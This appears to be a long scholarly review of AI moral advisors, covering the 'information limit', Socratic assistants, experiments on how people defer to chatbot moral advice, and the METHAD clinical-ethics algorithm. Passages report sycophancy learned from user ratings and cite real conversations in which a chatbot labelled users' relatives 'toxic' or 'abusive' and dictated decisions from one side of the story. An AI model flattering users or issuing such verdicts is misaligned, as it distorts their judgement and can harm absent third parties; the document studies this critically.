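The third premise rests on a confusion between recognising a good answer and finding one. Plenty of people can follow a proof that they could never have devised. Rodríguez-López and Rueda similarly reply that ordinary people have a lifetime of moral practice and can recognise a good moral argument. People can also judge an adviser by past results. For example, a man might react rashly and regret it once he has calmed down, while his friend tends to react at once in the way the man comes to endorse two days later. The man then has good evidence that his friend's judgement in the heat of the moment is better than his own.

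This test works only for mistakes the man eventually notices. If he has a lasting blind spot, he will think less of a friend who does not share it. Likewise, a user who rates an AI advisor by whether he later agrees with it will give high marks to one that shares his prejudices or flatters him. The difficulty that Liu and colleagues raise therefore applies in the cases where people most need correcting.

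The problem of the criterion also applies to information, since someone who receives it needs some idea of which facts matter. But users can often check a fact without first settling the moral question. The man can ring the care home and ask how many staff work at night, but he can't find out that way whether his mother's old wishes count for more than her present loneliness. The problem thus gives some support to the information limit, at least for facts that people can check, but it falls well short of showing that verdicts are useless.

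### Whether an AI could be a moral expert

Someone who thinks that AI systems could become moral experts may find all this caution excessive. Rodríguez-López and Rueda defend the possibility, beginning with human experts. They adopt a definition on which a moral expert either knows what people ought to do or can at least help them see more clearly what they have good moral reasons to do. They then answer four objections to the idea that anyone fits it:

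- Ethics has no objective truths to be an expert in. They reply that this is disputed, and that people accept expertise in fields such as film criticism where judgements may be subjective.
- Moral philosophers disagree. They think that people exaggerate the disagreement, some of which is about facts, and that the remedy is to consult more than one expert, as patients do.
- Everyone is a moral expert. Everyone does make moral judgements, they answer, but some people make them better.
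- Relying on experts conflicts with autonomy. It need not, in their view, because people can choose whom to consult and whether to follow the advice.

They then argue that an AI could qualify, and their candidate is SocrAI, Lara's version of the Socratic assistant. They leave open whether a machine can understand anything. They think it is enough for the AI to help the user understand, which it does if it can point out an ambiguous concept or a faulty inference.

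Their conclusion therefore challenges the information limit less than it appears to. SocrAI qualifies under the weaker half of the definition because it helps people see their reasons. Rodríguez-López and Rueda stress that it gives no advice of the form "you should do X", so its users have no verdict to defer to. An argument for letting AI systems issue verdicts would have to show that they meet the stronger half, which requires an expert to know what people ought to do.

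Richter doubts that anyone can establish this, since developers have no agreed set of correct moral answers to test a system against. Consulting several experts may also help less with machines than with people, because two chatbots that learned from much the same text could agree and both be wrong.

### Treating a verdict as evidence

Another proposal would let the advisor state a verdict but change what the user does with it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) asks how people should treat the output of an AI that is more reliable than they are. One answer is *preemptionism*, the view that an authority's judgement should replace the user's own reasons. Linda Zagzebski has defended this view for human authorities.

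A calculation shows the appeal of following the AI. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the user 70 percent, and their errors are independent. They will disagree in 34 of every 100 cases, and the AI will be right in 27 of those. A user who always follows the AI will be right 90 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for one who keeps his own view in a random half of the disagreements.

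Lange rejects preemptionism because users can know things that the AI has not considered, and because an opaque system with a good record can seem infallible. On his *total-evidence view*, the output is one reason among others, and the user weighs it with the rest. In practice, users should withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
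- Evidence suggests that the system is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Otherwise they defer. The view therefore still recommends a good deal of deference, though users have to stay alert for exceptions.

Lange is writing about expert fields such as medical imaging, and he thinks few current systems meet his standard even there. If someone extended his rule to moral verdicts, its exceptions would apply so often that the man with the ailing mother would hardly ever have to defer. Validation is difficult without agreed answers, and on any contested moral question some comparably thoughtful authority will disagree. The man also nearly always knows something relevant that he has not typed in, such as how his mother behaves when he drives her past her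 old school.

He could still count the verdict as one piece of evidence. But suppose the advisor mentions his mother's safety, her wishes and his sister's journey, and concludes that he should move his mother. If he has already weighed those three considerations, adding the verdict as a fourth counts them twice. The only new information is that a reliable judge balanced them this way, and nobody has a settled way to measure how reliably the advisor balances considerations. The total-evidence view is a reasonable way to handle a verdict that someone has already received, but it gives little reason to ask for one.

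### Authority and inspiration

Landes and colleagues approach the question by distinguishing two ways of learning from others. For example, Rahij notices that it is raining. If he tells Sonja and she takes his word for it, he acts as an *authority*, and her knowledge depends on his reliability. If he points at the window so that she looks for herself, he is a source of *inspiration*, and her knowledge depends on what she sees.

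A source can inspire people to learn something even when it is unreliable or insincere. Rahij often jokes to Sonja that she messed up the statistics in her new paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. People can learn from a language model in the same way, without knowing whether it believes or understands its output.

On this basis, Landes and colleagues distinguish two kinds of moral advisor: an *authority machine*, which produces advice for people to follow as it stands, and an *inspiration machine*, which produces material for them to think about. They count Giubilini and Savulescu's design as an authority machine even though it starts from the user's values. Once they have set up the software, users may feel that their moral work is done, and they have little reason to question advice based on principles they already think superior to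 other people's.

Which kind a system is depends on the attitude its design encourages in the user, not on the grammar of its output. "Are you sure you want the steak?" is a question, but it can work as an instruction. "Eating steak is right because it will bring you the most pleasure" is a flat moral claim, yet a diner who takes it as something to argue with may learn a good deal about why he orders steak.

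This complicates the information limit, which restricts what the advisor tells people. An advisor that follows the limit could still act as an authority by asking leading questions, and one that breaks it could give a provocative verdict that gets its user thinking. Still, developers control a system's output much more directly than its users' attitudes. Limiting output is a rough way to discourage deference, but developers can at least check that a system complies.

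Inspiration machines are difficult to get right because they need enough standing for people to take their questions seriously, but not so much that people simply adopt whatever the machine seems to favour. Sonja checks her work when a colleague trained in statistics asks whether she ran the right tests, but she usually laughs when Rahij asks the same thing. Landes and colleagues do not claim to know how to strike this balance, and note that it goes against the general expectation that digital assistants should make life easier.

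### The Socratic assistant

They prefer Lara and Deckers's Socratic assistant. It questions the user's answer, and can also explain what the main ethical theories imply about the issue, warn users who are too tired or hungry to decide well, and suggest how to carry out a decision once it is made. Lara would add virtual reality so that users could experience a situation from another person's position.

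An invented exchange about the care home shows how this might go. The man writes that he ought to move his mother because she would be safer. The assistant asks what he means by "safer", and he explains that she fell twice last winter. It asks whether he knows how often residents fall in the home, and when he says he doesn't, it finds the figures. Then it reminds him that he said earlier her wishes come first, and asks how this fits with a decision based on safety. He answers that she can no longer judge danger for herself. The assistant asks whether he would also overrule her about the sugar her doctor has warned her against. He says he would not, because he thinks she should eat what she likes. Now he has to find a relevant difference between falls and sugar, or give up one of his answers. The assistant does not tell him which to do or whether to move her.

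A strict reading of the information limit allows only the figures about falls, while a broad reading allows the whole exchange. The assistant does judge the man's arguments, and Lara expects that to have consequences. Answering the objection that an assistant without its own moral values would only train clever arguers, he claims that consistency, clear concepts and sound facts are enough to rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Ruling out positions in this way is still different from telling the user what to do.

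The two approaches differ more in purpose. An advisor that only supplies information saves its users work that a Socratic assistant would have them do. Rodríguez-López and Rueda report that Lara and Deckers think of their Socratic assistant as an instructor rather than a counsellor. If deskilling is the main worry, the Socratic assistant is better, because its users must practise the reasoning as well as reach the verdict. A plain answer may be better for someone who has to decide by Friday and wants to know how often residents fall. A single system could offer both, as in the exchange above. The Socratic assistant is best seen as one way to stay within the information limit, read broadly, and as an alternative only to advisors that report facts and do nothing else.

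Lara's assistant shares some of the weaknesses of other advisors. In the exchange, it tests the man's concern for safety but never asks whether his mother's wishes should come first. Different questions could have led him to the opposite conclusion. Users might also come to depend on the assistant to find their inconsistencies. Liu and colleagues object that an AI advisor, unlike a good human mentor, would not withdraw when its help was no longer needed. Lara intends his assistant to make people self-sufficient, but he does not say when it would stop helping.

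A more immediate problem is that people may not want a Socratic assistant. Lara concedes that many users will find the questioning unpleasant and that it will appeal only to those who already value an examined life. Richter argues that people need resistance to develop critical judgement, such as a good friend or teacher who doesn't approve of all their ideas. AI advisors, he argues, tend to remove that resistance by affirming what users already think. If so, the people who would gain most from a Socratic assistant are probably the most likely to choose a more agreeable chatbot instead.

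### The objection that information does not motivate

Someone can have all the facts, draw the right conclusion and still do nothing. Landes and colleagues describe a person who knows that he should give his spare money away, and that he should find out which charity does the most good, but keeps spending it on frivolous things. More information about charities will not help him much. This is a serious matter for Landes and colleagues because they count something as moral enhancement only if it improves people's motives.

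The objection is sound, but it is not a reason for an advisor to give verdicts. Liu and colleagues raise it against Giubilini and Savulescu's advisor, which does recommend actions, because a recommendation gives nobody an incentive to follow it. The spender already believes they ought to give, so a verdict of "You ought to give" would only repeat that belief.

Lara thinks an advisor could motivate people indirectly, because a convincing argument can stir desires and emotions. He also expects people to be moved more by conclusions they have worked for and regard as their own. This would favour leaving the verdict to the user, but Lara presents it as a plausible assumption and reports no test of it.

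A more direct method is the *nudge*, a change in how a choice is presented that makes one option more likely without forbidding the others. Lara accepts nudges that make people more reflective, such as a suggestion to wait before deciding, but objects to those that exploit mental shortcuts to push people towards a particular option. The first kind is compatible with the information limit. If the spender has already decided to give, the advisor could remind him on payday. It could probably get him to give more by showing him whichever photograph of a hungry child worked best on people like him, but then it would be relying on his reaction to the picture instead of on his decision.

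## Experiments on how people use AI moral advice

Several arguments for leaving the verdict to the user depend on predictions about what people do with advice. The argument from understanding, for example, is much stronger if people accept an advisor's conclusion without considering the reasons for it. Researchers have begun to test whether they do, and whether people respond differently to moral advice when they think an AI wrote it.

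### Advice with and without reasons

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) used the footbridge dilemma, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path. Each participant read a recommendation for or against pushing the stranger, then judged whether doing so would be right. The recommendation came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. The results cover 1,269 online panel members who could afterwards identify their advisor and the advice they had received.

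| Source and form of the advice | Thought it right to push, when advised to push | Thought it right to push, when advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect on participants' answers, and adding an argument did not significantly change that effect. When ChatGPT was the named source, opposite recommendations produced answers 43 percentage points apart with an argument and 54 points apart without one. Participants did notice the arguments, since they rated ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with an argument (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29).

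Krügel and colleagues suggest that dilemmas are uncomfortable, that any advice offers a way out, and that people justify taking the advice afterwards. Participants who followed ChatGPT's advice rated its moral authority lower than those who followed the same advice from a moral advisor, but found the advice more plausible. They may have made up for the weak source by persuading themselves that the advice was good. This explanation fits the ratings, but the experiment did not test it separately.

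The experiment had no group without advice and did not ask participants for their judgements beforehand, so it cannot show how many changed their minds. It also excluded participants who misremembered the advice, who may have been the people it influenced least. The footbridge case itself gives the main reason for pushing, that one death would prevent five, so participants could supply most of ChatGPT's argument themselves when the advice left it out.

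A better test uses less familiar cases and records what people think before they get advice. Ethan Landes, who helped draw the distinction between authority machines and inspiration machines, has since run such a test with two psychologists. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports three experiments on everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others. In one conflict, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would sell for $300 online.

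In the last experiment, 663 people in the UK marked what should be done on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). They then asked a chatbot called AdviceAI about other problems and got sensible answers. AdviceAI was in fact GPT-4o with the researchers' instructions. Finally they returned to the first conflict, and AdviceAI recommended the selfish option in one of three ways:

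- with plausible reasons, for example that the extra $100 could pay for education and that the uncle would probably understand;
- with no reasons, only a neutral restatement of the situation to make up the length;
- with absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel unappreciated at $200.

Participants who got plausible reasons for the advice, or no reasons, moved towards the selfish option, from an average of 25.3 to 16.9, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Those who got absurd reasons moved 6.9 points the other way. Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to the recommendation itself after quickly checking that nothing looks obviously wrong.

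That conclusion is a bit stronger than the data support. The group without reasons moved by 6.9 points, which implies a shift of about 10 points in the group with plausible reasons. The researchers chose a sample large enough to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation, or about nine points in the final answers, so they could have missed a real benefit of three points. The neutral restatement also mentioned the $300, which is the main reason for the selfish option, so some participants may have reconsidered a reason they already had instead of deferring.

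Still, two experiments with different dilemmas, panels and chatbots found no significant benefit from giving reasons. These results support the weakest premise of the argument from understanding, that verdicts encourage deference even when reasons come with them. An advisor that explains its verdict lets users follow its reasoning, but many probably do not.

### AI and human advisors compared

The two earlier experiments by Landes and colleagues tested whether the source of advice matters. In the first, 189 people read advice on six everyday conflicts. GPT-4o had written all of it, but half the participants thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice, and the supposed author made no significant difference.

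In the second experiment, 490 people talked to AdviceAI, which gave half of them useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the quality of this version at −33 and the competent version at 38. Both versions then gave the same competent advice on a conflict that participants had already judged. Advice to choose the selfish option moved people about 18 points towards it, whichever version they had used. The researchers had picked two conflicts on which advice had worked well in the first experiment, so the effect may be smaller for other conflicts.

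Wolff's (2026) University of Regensburg dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, compares AI and human advice in four studies. In the first, 1,168 participants, mostly students, worked through nine dilemmas. Some received advice with a short explanation, presented as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and a control group received no advice. Deontological advice, which tells people to keep to a moral rule, increased the odds of a rule-following choice by a factor of 1.75 when attributed to the AI and 1.78 when attributed to the expert. For a typical participant and dilemma, this raised the probability of a rule-following choice from about 42 to 56 percent. Utilitarian advice, which favours the best overall outcome, had no significant effect from either source.

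Odds ratios can make such effects look larger than they are. Participants' choices matched the advice 54.8 percent of the time when it came from the AI and 54.1 percent when it came from the expert. Because Wolff randomised which option the advice favoured, about half the choices would have matched even if everyone had ignored it. Two of the eight dilemmas in the main analysis were not moral dilemmas, such as whether to take the train or the bus.

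The remaining studies varied the situation:

- In the second, 754 people considered everyday conflicts that involved either someone close to them or a stranger. Both altruistic and selfish advice shifted their decisions, and the AI and human labels did not differ reliably. The human advice was supposedly the majority view in a survey, so this was not a comparison with an expert.
- In the third, participants saw advice from an AI and a human together. When the two agreed, most people followed them. When they disagreed, people went by the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, with no general preference for either source.
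- In the fourth, participants decided, received advice and decided again. They were much less likely to keep their first decision if the advice opposed it, and again it made no difference whether an AI or a human had given it.

None of these comparisons found that a human label made advice significantly more influential. The label could still have an effect, but the two odds ratios in Wolff's first study are so close that any difference there is probably small. The experiments compare labels on similar or identical text. A sister who knows the family might give quite different advice from a chatbot, and changing the label on a paragraph by GPT-4o cannot show how people would respond to her advice.

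Results on utilitarian advice conflict. It had no effect on Wolff's participants, but in the study by Krügel and colleagues, over 70 percent of participants advised to push the stranger thought that pushing him was right, although most people normally reject it. Wolff's advice was worded tentatively on purpose, which may explain some of the difference. The dilemmas and participants also differed, so these results don't show which moral outlooks an advisor could spread most easily.

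Wolff also asked how responsible people felt for their decisions, which bears on the worry that people given verdicts come to feel that the machine has decided. He concludes that advice made people feel less responsible in the easy dilemmas, but the coefficient he reports is positive, which would normally mean an increase. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the finding is poor evidence for limiting advisors to information.

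### How distrust and influence coexist

People say they trust AI moral advisors less than human ones. Myers and Everett (2025) found this in two experiments with over 2,000 people in the UK, reported in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*. Participants judged a dilemma, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers would not find the people hiding with it. They then read a recommendation from an AI or a human, with the same one-sentence justification in either case, and rated the advisor.

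Participants trusted the AI less than a human advisor and were less willing to rely on it for other issues. They would also blame someone more for following its advice. Even participants who agreed with the AI's recommendation expected to disagree with it more often in future than with a human who had recommended the same thing. Participants also distrusted both human and AI advisors that recommended killing one person as a means of saving others.

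Myers and Everett did not measure whether the advice changed anyone's judgement. Landes and colleagues measured this in their first experiment, along with how reliable participants found the advisor. Participants rated the human advisor as more reliable than the AI (57.6 out of 100, compared with 51.1), but the AI's advice changed their judgements just as much.

People can trust one advisor less than another and still follow its advice. A trust rating compares advisors, while a change in someone's answer shows only that the advice was good enough to act on. For example, a man who rates his doctor six out of seven for trust and a chatbot four will follow both if he takes advice from any source he rates at three or more. Landes and colleagues describe a similar habit of accepting advice that "seems good enough". Even the absurd version of AdviceAI could influence people once it produced a sensible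 paragraph.

People may also fail to notice the influence. In the last AdviceAI experiment, most participants said they would have given the same answer whatever the chatbot recommended. They also rejected the idea that its recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. The group that got plausible reasons reported more rethinking than the group that got none, although its answers did not shift significantly more. Users' own accounts of how they treat advice are therefore a poor guide to how they use it.

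Distrust may still affect whether people ask an AI for advice. These experiments gave participants the advice, but outside a study, people who distrust chatbots can choose not to use them. Low trust might therefore keep some people away from AI advisors while doing little to protect those who use them, who are the people the information limit is meant for.

The influence was also limited. After selfish advice with plausible reasons or no reasons, the average answer in the laptop experiment was still on the altruistic side of the scale. The experiments tested single pieces of advice about strangers in invented situations, and the answers had no real consequences. A long conversation about a user's own mother might have more effect, or it might have less because the user knows her.

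### Advice that users want to hear

Liu and colleagues predicted in 2022 that people would accept moral advice they liked and reject the rest. If an advisor learned from its users' reactions, it would then come to confirm what they already thought. Spelled out, the process has four steps:

1. The user accepts advice that fits his views and dismisses advice that does not.
2. The advisor treats acceptance as a sign that the advice was good.
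3. It gives more advice of the kind he accepts.
4. He takes its agreement as independent support and becomes more confident.

The evidence on the first step is mixed. In Myers and Everett's experiments, agreement with the advice was one of the strongest predictors of trust in the advisor, with a coefficient of 0.48 to 0.63, compared with 0.14 to 0.32 for having a human advisor instead of an AI. A 2025 study by Liu and Moore, which Wolff summarises, also found that people endorse an AI's moral judgements more readily when these match their own political and moral outlook.

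But advice can still sway people who disagree with it. Wolff's participants often gave up a decision they had just made when the advice opposed it. In the experiment with useful and useless versions of AdviceAI, participants trusted it less when it gave selfish advice, yet that advice moved them further on average than altruistic advice did. Some of this difference may arise only because most people began on the altruistic side, which left selfish advice more room to move them.

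People also sometimes welcome advice that conflicts with their principles. Someone who believes in keeping promises may be glad to hear that he can take the extra $100. Wolff describes earlier research by Krügel's group in which people used an algorithm's unethical advice to justify outcomes that benefited them. An advisor that learned to please such a user would undermine his principles.

The other steps depend on how people rate advice, because ratings can be used to train a model. Developers often train a preference model on people's choices between answers and use its scores to train the chatbot. *Who's in Charge?* explains that this can encourage *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy. The process that Liu and colleagues feared could therefore happen even without an advisor that learns from one person. If many people give better ratings to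 advice they agree with, the chatbot may learn to agree with everyone. This is true even though some of them would change their minds after hearing the opposite advice, because they would still rate it lower.

Data from real users fit this concern. *Who's in Charge?* examined feedback on conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, including some that might lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not their own or to actions against their values. Users gave the conversations with these risks a thumbs-up more often than average. A preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers also sometimes scored the more problematic reply higher. However, users who leave feedback may not be typical, and they may have liked the conversations for another reason, such as comfort at a bad time. The study also allows that some people really want to defer.

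An advisor that only supplies information could be sycophantic too, by choosing facts that suit what the user already hopes to do.

### Inconsistent and biased advice

If people tend to follow whatever an advisor recommends, the way it arrives at its recommendations matters a great deal. In late 2022, ChatGPT sometimes advised sacrificing one person to save five and sometimes advised against it, depending only on how the question was worded. Krügel and colleagues took the transcripts for their experiment from those answers. Two people with the same question could receive opposite advice, and the experiment suggests that many would have accepted either answer.

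By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote their paper, ChatGPT recognised this dilemma and no longer took a side. Wolff cites a 2025 study by Coleman and colleagues that found that newer models make more consistent moral judgements. This is an improvement for a single user, but the judgements can still be wrong, because a model can be consistently biased. Earlier experiments also found that irrelevant stories could shift some models' verdicts.

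An advisor that consistently favours one side also shifts a population's choices more than one that answers at random, because random answers push people in different directions and their effects partly cancel out. If a popular chatbot always favoured the rule-following option, and its users responded as Wolff's participants did to deontological advice, about 14 more in every hundred would choose that option.

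### Moral advice in real conversations

All these experiments gave advice to people who had not asked for it. *Who's in Charge?*, which comes from researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and another research group, looks at what people bring to a chatbot on their own. It covers 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, which the researchers rated with Clio, an analysis tool designed to protect users' privacy. For each conversation they assessed three risks:

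- *reality distortion*, where the user could come to hold false beliefs about the world;
- *value judgement distortion*, where the user hands moral judgements over to the AI;
- *action distortion*, where the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on values, for example by sending messages the AI has written.

The second risk is closest to the concern behind the information limit. In some of the study's examples of AI as moral arbiter, the chatbot called users' partners or relatives "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive" and told users what to do about the relationship, though it had heard only one side. Such a verdict can harm someone who has no chance to correct it. The arguments about users' understanding and skill leave out this reason for withholding a verdict.

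Severe reality distortion, the most common of the three severe forms, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, and severe value judgement distortion was rarer still. The risks were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle, health and wellness. Moderate and severe cases became more frequent in feedback data from late 2024 to late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether this was because the chatbot, its users or the mix of people leaving feedback had changed.

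The low overall rate is less reassuring about moral advice than about chatbots in general, because the 1.5 million conversations include people who wanted help with technical work and had no moral question to hand over. Someone designing a moral advisor would need to know the share of conversations about moral decisions in which the user gave up the judgement, which must be higher than the share of all conversations. The severe rate also leaves out milder cases, such as someone who asks once whether to forgive a friend and does what the chatbot suggests.

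The ratings mostly concern what a conversation could lead to, since the researchers seldom saw what users did next, though some users came back to say they regretted sending messages the AI had drafted, with comments like "it wasn't me". The study also covers only one company's chatbot. It shows that people outside the laboratory do let an AI make moral judgements for them, but it cannot show whether they would have judged better if the AI had given them only facts.

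### A direct test of the information limit

None of the experiments described here tests the information limit, under which an AI gives facts, and on a broad reading arguments, but no recommendation. Everyone who received advice in these experiments received a recommendation. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues removed the reasons but kept the recommendation.

A direct test would compare the different outputs on the same decision. In the laptop case, participants would first say what the seller should do, and the researchers would then assign them to one of five groups:

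- no advice, to show how much answers change when people simply think again;
- facts, such as what similar laptops cost and whether the uncle could find another for $200;
- facts with arguments on each side;
- a verdict with reasons;
- a verdict alone.

To measure influence fairly, the researchers would also have to vary which side the advice favoured. Half of each advised group would get a verdict for the uncle, or facts and arguments that on balance helped his case, and the other half would get the opposite. With about 220 people in each of the nine resulting groups, as in the last AdviceAI experiment, the test would need roughly 2,000 participants. This is manageable, since Myers and Everett had more than that across their studies.

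Besides measuring how far answers moved, the researchers could ask participants to explain their decision to an imaginary uncle, and then to judge a changed case in which he says he has found a better laptop and no longer wants this one. Participants who understood that the promise was what mattered should see that the seller is now free to take the $300, while those who remembered only "sell it to your uncle" might not. The researchers could also slip a false price into the advice and see which groups noticed.

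If selected facts swayed people as much as verdicts did, the information limit would protect users less than its defenders hope. If people who got a verdict with reasons handled the changed case as well as those who got only facts, the argument from understanding would be much weaker. The results may well vary with the decision, so the test would need several cases, including some from participants' own lives. Even then, a single session could not measure deskilling.

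## Restricting an advisor to one domain, with clinical ethics as the test

Supporters of limiting an advisor to one domain hope that it would be easier to build, test and correct than one that takes any moral question. Medicine is a good field for testing this hope because Liu and colleagues suggest it and researchers there have got as far as building prototypes.

### Four ways of being narrow

Liu's 2023 slide speaks of specific contexts but does not say what makes a context specific. An advisor can be narrow in at least four ways:

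- *Subject matter.* It covers one field, such as clinical ethics or the environmental cost of travel.
- *Kind of user.* It serves only nurses and doctors, for example, or only a single person.
- *Set of principles.* It reasons from one moral outlook, whatever the question.
- *Type of decision.* It answers one form of question, such as whether to give a treatment.

A system can be narrow in one of these ways and unrestricted in the others. *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes Klincewicz's proposal for software that nudges people with Stoic exercises, such as asking what is within their control or imagining a calamity. Its principles are narrow, but anyone could use it for any problem. The carbon calculator, by contrast, handles one kind of question about travel and has no moral theory.

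An advisor restricted to medical decisions would still be too broad if it ignored the differences between kinds of users. A doctor and a patient's daughter can ask the same question about the same operation and need different help. The doctor has professional duties to this patient and to others, and her training has taught her the terms for discussing them. The daughter may also have to think about her job, her brother and a promise she made to her father.

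### The case against a general advisor

Moral principles conflict, and each has exceptions. Liu and colleagues give the example of a built-in rule against all violence, which fails when someone has to tackle an armed attacker. A general advisor would have to handle many such principles at once. Ten principles make 45 pairs that could conflict, not counting exceptions. People often cope by considering only one aspect of a decision, but a general advisor is meant to take everything into account. Liu and colleagues doubt that designers could set numerical thresholds that resolve all these conflicts consistently.

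This argument works best against software that applies stated rules. A language model has no thresholds for anyone to set and will produce an answer to almost any conflict, but it is hard to tell whether the answer is good.

People's values also change. Liu and colleagues mention that the spread of hate speech has altered views of free speech, and that watching the video of George Floyd's murder could quickly change someone's values. A user could update her settings, but she might not notice the change until she had already acted on outdated advice. Drawing on research on decision-making, they also argue that people partly construct their values to suit the options and surroundings they face. If so, a user could never sit down and enter her true values. Liu and colleagues regard this flexibility as a useful part of human thinking that an advisor should not try to remove.

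Giubilini and colleagues accept much of this and propose a personalised advisor. Their hypothetical iSAGE would be a language model fine-tuned on material the user has chosen, such as written reflections, social media posts, answers to ethical questionnaires and transcripts of conversations about dilemmas. It could also learn from the user's behaviour. The model would infer the user's values from this record and track them as they changed, so the user would not have to know them in advance.

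Giubilini and colleagues give the example of an environmentalist whose family lives a long flight away. Suppose iSAGE finds that he has flown home every Christmas for five years. This could mean that he puts family first, or that he gives in each year and regrets it, and he would want only the first to guide his next decision. His written reflections, if he has any, might help show which is true. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that it remains uncertain whether language models can provide such insight.

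Queloz (2025) raises a more general problem in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. He holds that truth in normative domains such as ethics is *asystematic*, meaning it does not form a tidy system. For example, someone who knows that he ought to keep promises and ought not to lie cannot work out from this what to do when keeping a promise requires a lie.

This view might seem to favour advisors that fit themselves to each person. Leuenberger (2025), in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, a commentary on an earlier paper by Queloz, opposes them, and Queloz develops the argument that asystematicity counts against personalised advisors and in favour of generalist ones. It can be reconstructed as follows:

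1. A personalised advisor has a limited record of one person's judgements.
2. To advise on a new kind of case, it has to extrapolate from that record.
3. Extrapolation is reliable only if the judgements belong to a system in which some of them imply others.
4. Moral judgements largely do not form such a system.

An advisor that draws on many people's judgements is more likely to have data on a case similar to the new one. This argument would apply to iSAGE, although its first premise would be weaker for a user with a long and detailed record.

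Queloz adds that asystematicity limits generalist advisors too. More data gives them more precedents, but no rule for deciding between precedents that conflict.

"Generalist" here means that an advisor is not fitted to one person. Such an advisor can still keep to one subject, for instance by drawing on the decisions of many hospital committees. The argument gives some support to this design, because a field with many recorded cases leaves smaller gaps between cases for the advisor to fill. But it gives no reason to expect the field to be free of unresolved conflicts.

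### Why medicine looked promising

Liu and colleagues give three reasons for starting with an advisor for clinicians. Hospitals already have credentialed clinical ethicists who could help to design it. Medicine produces vast amounts of data, such as electronic health records. And clinicians share a moral framework, *principlism*, which Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in 1979. It consists of four principles:

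- respect for autonomy: honour the patient's own choices;
- beneficence: promote the patient's welfare;
- non-maleficence: do not inflict harm;
- justice: distribute healthcare resources fairly.

None of these principles always takes priority. When a patient whose capacity to decide is in doubt refuses a treatment that would clearly help, autonomy and beneficence conflict. Someone has to specify what each requires in this case and weigh them against each other.

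The shared framework is the most useful of the three advantages because it gives the advisor a starting point that its users already accept, and a professional code changes more slowly than one person's values. Ethicists can also identify the software's mistakes. The data is less helpful than it sounds, because health records show what doctors did and how patients fared, but not whether the doctors acted rightly.

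### METHAD, an algorithm for clinical ethics

*Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (Meier, Hein and colleagues, 2022) describes METHAD, a program built to find out whether an algorithm could apply principlism to real cases. The earlier program, MedEthEx, handled only one dilemma, in which a competent patient refuses a beneficial treatment. METHAD handles cases ranging from abortion to the withdrawal of life support, but the question is always whether to go ahead with a medical intervention.

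The user of METHAD enters 20 values for each case. Some describe the patient's health and the likely outcome without the intervention. The values for beneficence cover how much the intervention might lengthen the patient's life or improve its quality, how likely this is, and which of the two the patient cares about more. Those for non-maleficence cover possible harms, their likelihood and the patient's willingness to take the risk. Those for autonomy cover whether the patient is of age and can make the decision, with two intermediate grades between "fully capable" and "not capable". If capacity is impaired, the values also cover any advance directive and how well it fits the situation, or a surrogate and how well that person knows the patient's wishes. If nobody knows those wishes, the recommendation is supposed to depend only on benefits and harms.

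These values enter a *fuzzy cognitive map*, a network whose nodes stand for things people can name, such as the patient's capacity or the principle of autonomy. Each link has a weight, positive or negative. At every step a node adds up the values of the nodes that feed into it, multiplied by their weights, and an S-shaped function *f* converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1. In a simple form,

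*A*<sub>*i*</sub>(*t* + 1) = *f*(Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> *A*<sub>*j*</sub>(*t*))

where *A*<sub>*i*</sub> is the value of node *i* and *w*<sub>*ji*</sub> is the weight of the link from node *j* to node *i*. Suppose, with invented weights, that capacity counts for 0.8 and being of age for 0.4. An adult with full capacity gives the autonomy node a sum of 1.2, which the common logistic function turns into about 0.77. An adult without capacity gives 0.4, which becomes about 0.60. The autonomy node then passes its value on, and the process repeats until the numbers settle. The final output runs from 0, strongly against the intervention, to 1, strongly in favour.

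A *genetic algorithm* set the weights. It started with random sets of weights, kept those whose outputs came closest to the answers treated as correct, combined them, made occasional random changes and repeated the process. Those answers came from 69 cases in published casebooks. Where a book gave no preferred solution, the team's own ethicists supplied the decision they thought a clinical ethics committee would most likely reach. The researchers also added altered versions of cases, with one value changed at a time, so that the program could learn the effect of each factor.

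They trained METHAD on two thirds of the cases, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with three different splits. An output of 0.5 or more counted as a recommendation to intervene.

| Type of case | Cases | Agreement, training cases | Agreement, test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning of life, pregnancy and abortion | 8 | 82% | 68% |
| Consent in minors | 11 | 94% | 81% |
| Advance directives and consent in adults | 13 | 97% | 75% |
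| Patient's refusal of treatment | 11 | 100% | 92% |
| Futile treatment | 9 | 87% | 60% |
| Withholding or withdrawing treatment | 14 | 95% | 83% |
| Mental health | 3 | 68% | 27% |
| All | 69 | 92% | 75% |

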